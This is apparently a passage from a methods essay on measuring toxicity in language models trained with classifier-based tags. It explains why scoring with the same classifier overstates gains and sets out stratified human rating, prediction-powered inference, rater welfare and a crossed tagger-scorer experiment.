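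OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, as well as this alias, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the service for offering only the alias. Researchers should request the dated version and report its name. They may be using the alias without having chosen it, since Mozilla.ai's page *OpenAI Moderation* gives it as the default in the company's screening software.

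Even a dated version lasts only as long as OpenAI offers it. Two older aliases, "text-moderation-latest" and "text-moderation-stable", both pointed to text-moderation-007, which OpenAI now lists as deprecated. Access to the old models ended on 27 October 2025, according to toddviola (2025), a developer who had to update a website that relied on them.

OpenAI's replacement moderation model was based on GPT-4o. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* explains that its scores are calibrated to reflect how likely the text is to match a category, so a score of 0.6 from the new model may not mean the same as 0.6 from the old one. The service has 13 categories, such as hate, harassment and violence, but none for toxicity, so a team that switches to it from Perspective also changes what it measures.

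Language-model judges that run on a company's servers have the same weakness. TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models* reports that, from 1 December 2026, Google answers requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If so, a researcher who reran an old evaluation that used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge would get a different judge, even with the same code.

**Open-weight guard models**, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that check text against written instructions. Researchers can keep the weights fixed, but the scores also depend on the instructions. If one team tells the model to flag "insults and threats" and another team using the same model adds "demeaning remarks about a group", the sentence about the valley people and the spoons could pass the first check and fail the second.

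Discourse, which makes forum software, found that its toxicity classifiers flagged too much on its more lenient forums. It planned to replace the classifiers with a language model whose instructions each forum's administrators could edit. This would suit moderation because each forum could set its own standard, but toxicity rates from forums with different instructions wouldn't be comparable. Researchers who use a guard model as a scorer need to publish its name, full instructions and threshold, and rescore their baseline whenever they change any of the three.

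## How can a tagging study be tested without the loop?

Researchers can avoid the loop by having people rate a random sample of each model's outputs, including outputs that the tagging classifier did not flag. About 1,000 rated outputs per model would be enough to distinguish a real tenfold drop in toxicity from the 2.6-fold drop in the worked example. The tagging classifier's own score is still worth publishing because it measures how well the model learned to avoid text that the classifier labels toxic.

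### What the tagging classifier's score is good for

The classifier's score shows whether the model learned the tag. If the classifier flags as many outputs under the "good" tag as it flags from an ordinary model, the training has failed, and there is little point in paying people to rate the text. Scoring the same model under the "bad" tag and with no tag also helps. If the scores hardly differ, the tags have little effect on the model's output, and any improvement came from something else.

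For some goals, such as following the Python style rules that Korbak and colleagues used, the score is nearly sufficient. But it doesn't measure whether the code works, and because it counts violations per character, a model could lower it by adding long, correctly formatted comments.

The personal data task falls between code style and toxicity because its detector, Scrubadub, combines fixed patterns with a trained model. The patterns find email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers, and they nearly define what counts as one. The model finds the names of people, places and organisations. It can miss an unusual name, and it may flag "Paris" in a travel article that reveals nothing private. A human check is therefore more useful for names than for card numbers.

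Toxicity has no such patterns, so the classifier's score can only supplement human ratings. Welbl and colleagues based their main targets on human ratings and reported automatic scores for consistency with earlier work.

### Does a shared bias leave the ranking intact?

Researchers could argue that a circular score still ranks methods correctly if the classifier underestimates toxicity equally for every method.

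Several studies seem to support this defence. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training*, Perspective and human raters ranked 19 models in nearly the same order. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) reports that Detoxify and another toxicity detector ranked generated text almost identically. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024), Perspective and an open-weight classifier gave the same relative results for a detoxifier trained on Jigsaw data. Only the comparison with human raters tests the defence directly, because two classifiers that share their errors will also agree on a wrong ranking.

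*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) used a wider range of scorers. It compared several ways of training a model by reinforcement learning, all rewarded by the same hate-speech classifier. When a different classifier scored the outputs, the two best methods had about a tenth of the toxicity of the standard method. That classifier's name suggests it was built for Danish, but the prompts were English, so the results from three other toxicity judges matter more. The gains also held under those judges, so large differences between methods can evidently survive a change of scorer.

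The defence fails when two methods leave different amounts of toxicity that the classifier misses. Suppose one model is the tagged model from the worked example, and another was trained on text labelled with its web address and is prompted with Wikipedia's address. Wikipedia contains few insults or sneers, so the second model might write fewer of both.

| Out of 10,000 outputs | Tags from the classifier | Tags from web addresses |
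|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 54 | 90 |
| Flagged and toxic | 35 | 58 |
| Toxic but not flagged | 158 | 60 |
| All toxic outputs | 193 | 118 |

The classifier rates the first model as less toxic, at 0.54 per cent against 0.90 per cent for the second. But the true rates are 1.93 per cent for the first model and 1.18 per cent for the second, so the second is less toxic. The first model produces 23 fewer toxic texts that the classifier catches, but 98 more that the classifier misses.

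The ranking is most reliable when the methods differ only in how strongly they apply the same labels, such as tagging 50 or 90 per cent of the eligible passages. It is less reliable for comparing tagging with filtering, even when both use the same classifier. The filter that Korbak and colleagues used drops whole documents, so an open insult in a document can lead to the removal of a sneer that the classifier missed. Sentence tags would leave that sneer among the "good" text. Detoxify's scores might then favour tagging over filtering by more than people would.

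Changing the scorer can also change the size of an improvement without reversing it. *DSCD* (2025) reports lower detoxification scores when GPT-4o replaced a classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model. The paper attributes this to the older classifier mostly recognising particular words. The method still made the outputs safer according to GPT-4o's scores.

### Rating flagged and unflagged outputs

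A direct test needs human ratings of two random samples from each model, one of outputs the tagging classifier flagged and one of outputs it passed.

1. Every model writes the same number of texts from the same prompts.
2. The tagging classifier sorts each model's outputs into flagged and unflagged.
3. The researchers draw a random sample from each group. If a group is small, they take all of it.
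4. They shuffle the samples from all the models together. Raters see neither the name of the model nor the classifier's verdict.
5. For each model, the researchers multiply the share of toxic texts in each group by that group's share of all outputs, and add the results.

Suppose a tagged model writes 10,000 texts and the classifier flags 54. People rate all 54 and a random 1,000 of the other 9,946.

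| Group | Share of all outputs | Rated | Judged toxic | Contribution to the toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.54% | 54 | 35 | 0.35% |
| Unflagged | 99.46% | 1,000 | 16 | 1.59% |

The estimate is 1.94 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Nearly all of that margin comes from the unflagged sample, so halving the margin would take about 4,000 ratings of unflagged text. Because 16 is a small count, a more careful interval is slightly lopsided, from about 1.3 to 2.9 per cent.

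That is precise enough to detect the distortion in the worked example. Suppose people also rate 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged outputs from the ordinary model, and the estimate is 5 per cent. The drop is then 2.6-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.7-fold to 4-fold, which excludes the tenfold drop measured with the classifier.

Raters who check only the flagged outputs can't find the toxic texts that the classifier missed. Their ratings of the 54 flagged texts would be the same whether the other 9,946 contained no toxic texts or 500. The ratings would show only that 35 of the 54 flags were right, and therefore that at least 0.35 per cent of the 10,000 outputs were toxic.

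Asking people only about texts on which the classifier is unsure would miss its confident errors. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports such errors in a safety judge that passes uncertain cases on for a second opinion. The judge confidently approved 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2 per cent, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two other safety classifiers, set to pass on the same share of cases, confidently missed 10.9 and 12.4 per cent. None of these misses would have been passed on for a second opinion. The similar rates don't prove that all three missed the same responses.

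A small sample of unflagged texts is weak evidence that the classifier missed little. If people read 100 of these texts and find nothing toxic, the true toxic rate among all unflagged texts could still be nearly 3 per cent. With 1,000 texts, the upper limit is about 0.3 per cent.

### Using a second classifier to choose the sample

Researchers can learn more from the same number of human ratings by using a second classifier to divide the 9,946 unflagged outputs into those it flags and those it also passes. The human raters still decide what counts as toxic.

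In the worked example, classifier B makes errors independently of classifier A. It would flag about 306 of the outputs that classifier A did not, including 110 of the 158 toxic ones. People could rate all 306, the 54 that classifier A flagged, and a random 694 of the rest. The total is again 1,054 texts, but the margin of error would shrink from about 0.8 points to between 0.5 and 0.6. If classifier B missed all the toxic texts that classifier A misses, it would save no work, but the estimate would still be unbiased because people make every judgment.

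Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this approach on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. They sorted items into ten groups by automatic score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and took a weighted average of the groups' mean human ratings. In all the main comparisons, this was more accurate than the same number of human ratings without grouping by score. On one set of preferences, leaving out the grouping raised the mean squared error by 62 per cent.

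They also tried using fewer ratings for groups where the automatic scores seemed certain. This halved the error for one system and raised it by 72 per cent for another. For the system that did worst, the rule cut the top group's ratings from 25 to 5 because the scores there were close to 1, but people agreed with only 77 per cent of those scores.

A tagging study would have the same problem at the other end of the scale. The classifier is most confident that a text is harmless when the score is near zero, but toxic text in a blind spot also scores near zero. Researchers should therefore keep a large sample from the group with the lowest scores. Toxicity is also much rarer than the outcomes in these datasets, so the reported gains may not carry over to a tagging study.

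### Correcting automatic scores with human ratings

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human ratings with many automatic scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate the average automatic score, measure its average error on the items that people rated, and subtract that error. For toxicity,

estimate = flagged rate on all outputs − average of (classifier's answer − human answer) on the rated outputs,

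where each answer is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless.

Suppose people rate a random 1,000 outputs of the tagged model and find 2 false alarms and 16 misses. The average error is (2 − 16)/1,000, or −1.4 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 0.54 + 1.4, or 1.94 per cent.

The method assumes that the rated outputs are a random sample of the text under study, and that nobody used their ratings to build the classifier. A tagging loop doesn't violate either assumption, but choosing the classifier's threshold with the same ratings would violate the second. The method doesn't assume that the classifier is accurate.

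*Revisiting inference after prediction*, a 2023 comparison of such methods, found that prediction-powered inference gave valid confidence intervals, while an earlier method did so only under very strong assumptions.

Researchers need separate ratings of each model's outputs, because ratings of the ordinary model's outputs can't be used to correct the tagged model's score. In the worked example, classifier A makes more false alarms (1.9 per cent of ordinary texts) than misses (1.5 per cent), so its average error is +0.4 points. Subtracting that from the tagged model's score of 0.54 per cent gives 0.14 per cent, which is even further from the true rate of 1.93 per cent. The Rogan-Gladen correction also fails when it uses the ordinary model's ratings, as the earlier estimate of −2.1 per cent showed.

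Good predictions can greatly reduce the number of human ratings needed. In a test with galaxy images, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, compared with 449 without predictions. The possible reduction is much smaller for a tagged model because the classifier catches so little of the remaining toxicity.

*PPI++*, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), handles weak predictions by adjusting how much they count. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), gives formulas for comparing these methods. The table uses these formulas to give 95 per cent margins of error, in percentage points, for the worked example, with 1,000 rated outputs and 10,000 others that only a classifier has scored.

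| Method | With classifier A | With independent classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the same ratings | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Classifier A hardly helps. Classifier B catches more of the toxic text, but its false alarms make ordinary prediction-powered inference less precise than human ratings alone. PPI++ gives those predictions less weight and does slightly better. This ranking of the methods agrees with a proof by Chen and colleagues that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

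Lee and colleagues also work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than using the same number of ratings directly on the outputs. By their formula, if about 2 per cent of outputs are toxic, even a judge that catches every toxic text must be right on more than 98 per cent of harmless ones. A judge that catches 70 per cent of toxic texts must be right on about 99.5 per cent of harmless ones. They tested seven judges on chatbot comparisons, where the outcomes are far more evenly balanced, and none was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise.

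Researchers can also combine these corrections with separate samples from each group of text. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, expect this to help when an automatic rater is more accurate on some groups than on others. But if the groups are just "flagged" and "unflagged", the classifier gives the same answer throughout each group, so the correction changes nothing. With finer scores, the correction helps slightly. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that, after sampling by score, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 per cent.

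Other recent methods place limits on the judge's error rates, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Those limits would have to hold for the tagged model's outputs. In the worked example, classifier A's sensitivity falls from 70 to 18 per cent after tagging, so a lower limit of 60 per cent, reasonable for ordinary text, would exclude the true sensitivity.

For most tagging studies, separate random samples and a weighted average of human ratings are the sensible default. The more complicated methods save few ratings here, and researchers can easily misuse them by applying error rates measured on the wrong text.

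### When the raters miss things or disagree

Human raters also miss some toxic texts, especially when such texts are rare. In the unflagged sample above, a rater would read about 60 harmless texts for each toxic one and might stop paying close attention. If raters missed 30 per cent of the toxic texts in that sample, the true toxicity rate would be about 2.6 per cent, not 1.9.

Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this problem on a platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the images to be labeled showed abnormal cells. The researchers varied how often such cells appeared in practice items with known answers, and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability. They recommend adjusting the mix of practice items, asking for probabilities, and then recalibrating the answers. Toxic texts make up far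 less than a fifth of an unflagged sample, so the problem could be worse there.

Researchers running a toxicity study could mix in some texts that experts have already agreed are toxic or non-toxic, including veiled insults. These texts would keep raters alert and show how often they miss veiled insults. The researchers would leave these texts out of the toxicity estimate.

Raters can also share the classifier's blind spots, since classifiers learn from human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if human labels contain errors, a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the raters rather than with the truth. The paper's correction needs the raters' error rates and assumes that the judge and the raters err independently. That assumption is doubtful if the raters resemble the people who labelled the classifier's training data. A panel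 that includes members of the groups mentioned in the texts would be a better safeguard.

Some disagreements between raters aren't errors. Hartmann and colleagues argue that disagreement is useful information about a disputed concept, and that researchers should report it by the raters' identity and the group targeted instead of averaging the ratings. With three raters per text, the result can depend heavily on how many must call a text toxic for it to count as toxic. The middle row below repeats the earlier example, and the other counts are invented.

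| A text counts as toxic if | Flagged texts, out of 54 | Unflagged texts, out of 1,000 | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters say so | 20 | 6 | 0.8% |
| At least two say so | 35 | 16 | 1.9% |
| At least one says so | 46 | 45 | 4.9% |

No single row is correct. If the tagged model is less toxic than the ordinary model under all three rules, the conclusion doesn't depend on which rule is used. If it improves only under the strictest rule, the tags may have removed flagrant abuse and left the remarks that people disagree about.

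### Cost and harm to raters

Comparing a tagged model with an ordinary one requires ratings of 2,254 texts. With three raters per text and 20 seconds per rating, this takes about 38 hours, not counting rater training and breaks. A team that can pretrain a language model can afford this, although comparing several models, languages or groups of raters would multiply the cost.

Pozzobon and colleagues warn that reading highly toxic text can do lasting psychological harm. This design exposes people to less of it than a sample chosen for high scores would. In the example, only about 51 of the tagged model's 1,054 rated texts are toxic. For the ordinary model, rating 200 of the 540 flagged texts instead of all 540 spares raters about 220 toxic texts and barely changes the margin of error. Using known toxic texts as attention checks increases raters' exposure, so researchers should use few of them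 and favour veiled insults over extreme abuse. They should also tell raters what to expect and let them skip texts or stop without losing pay.

### Crossing two taggers with two scorers

Human ratings measure how toxic a model is. A crossed experiment would also measure how much a model's score improves when the classifier that tagged its training text also scores its outputs. Researchers would tag the same training text once with classifier A and once with classifier B, and train a model on each version. Both classifiers and human raters would then score these two models and an ordinary model. The classifiers should label the same share of the text "bad", and training should otherwise be identical.

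If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the worked example gives these toxicity rates:

| Model | Scored by A | Scored by B | Rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.40% | 5.40% | 5.00% |
| Tagged with A | 0.54% | 3.31% | 1.93% |
| Tagged with B | 3.31% | 0.54% | 1.93% |

Each tagged model improves tenfold when scored by the classifier that tagged its training text, but only 1.6-fold when scored by the other classifier. The advantage of using the same classifier for both can't come from one classifier being a better tagger or a stricter scorer. A better tagger would affect its model's scores from both classifiers, and a stricter scorer would affect the scores it gives both models.

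Low off-diagonal scores are harder to interpret, because only human ratings can show whether the classifiers are both accurate or share the same errors. If classifiers A and B made identical errors, all four scores for the tagged models would be 0.54 per cent, but people would still find 1.93 per cent of outputs toxic. If both classifiers were almost perfect, the four scores would also agree, but people would find little toxicity.

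No one appears to have published the full experiment with toxicity tags. *Dr. Post-Training* covers part of it, training with one classifier's scores and testing with several others. The closest match comes from machine translation. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used three automatic quality metrics to choose training examples. They trained one model per metric on the 80,000 examples that metric rated highest out of 10 million, and one more model on a random selection. The table shows English-to-Chinese results, where higher scores are better except for MetricX. ChrF is a simpler metric that compares short strings of characters with a reference translation.

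| Training examples chosen by | CometKiwi score | xCOMET score | MetricX score (lower is better) | ChrF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Each of the three metrics ranked the model trained on its own selection first, which is strong evidence against relying on a shared scorer to rank similar methods. The metrics rated all three selections above a random one, except that ChrF rated the model trained on MetricX's selection slightly below it, so the direction of the improvement looks mostly dependable.

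On each metric, the metric's own model led the runner-up by a modest margin, equal to 10 to 18 per cent of that model's gain over random selection. The three metrics may share errors, which would hide part of the distortion. The paper doesn't report human ratings for these models.

The distortion was stronger when a metric chose among finished translations. Choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered the score on another metric, ChrF, from 43.23 to 39.75. Tagging is more like selecting training data, where the distortion was milder, so its distortion may be closer to that. But the size of the effect may not carry over, because translation metrics measure a quality that most text has to some degree, while a toxicity classifier detects something rare.

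For a toxicity version, Detoxify would be a good choice for classifier A because the results would be comparable with those of Korbak and colleagues. Classifier B should have different training data, labellers and, if possible, a different underlying language model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that groups of reward models are more robust to optimisation if their members were pretrained separately than if only their final training differed, although all members still shared some failures. Using saved copies of both classifiers would also keep the study from depending on a service that could change or close.

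The test would need little computing at the scale of the 2023 study. Training a 124-million-parameter model on 3.32 billion tokens takes roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one modern data-centre GPU can do in about a day or less. The human ratings for the three models would take about 55 hours at the same pace as before. A small experiment wouldn't show how large the effect is in a frontier model, but it would be the first direct measurement of the advantage for toxicity tags.

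### What to publish

The earlier advice to publish outputs, scores and scoring dates applies here too. A tagging study also has two thresholds to report, one for the training text and one for the outputs.

The human ratings need similar documentation. A useful release would include each rater's verdict, the instructions raters received, whether the classifier had flagged each text, and the total numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs from which the researchers drew their samples. In the worked example, people judged 51 of 1,054 texts toxic. Without the totals, a reader might report a toxicity rate of 4.8 per cent, when the correctly weighted estimate is 1.9 per cent.
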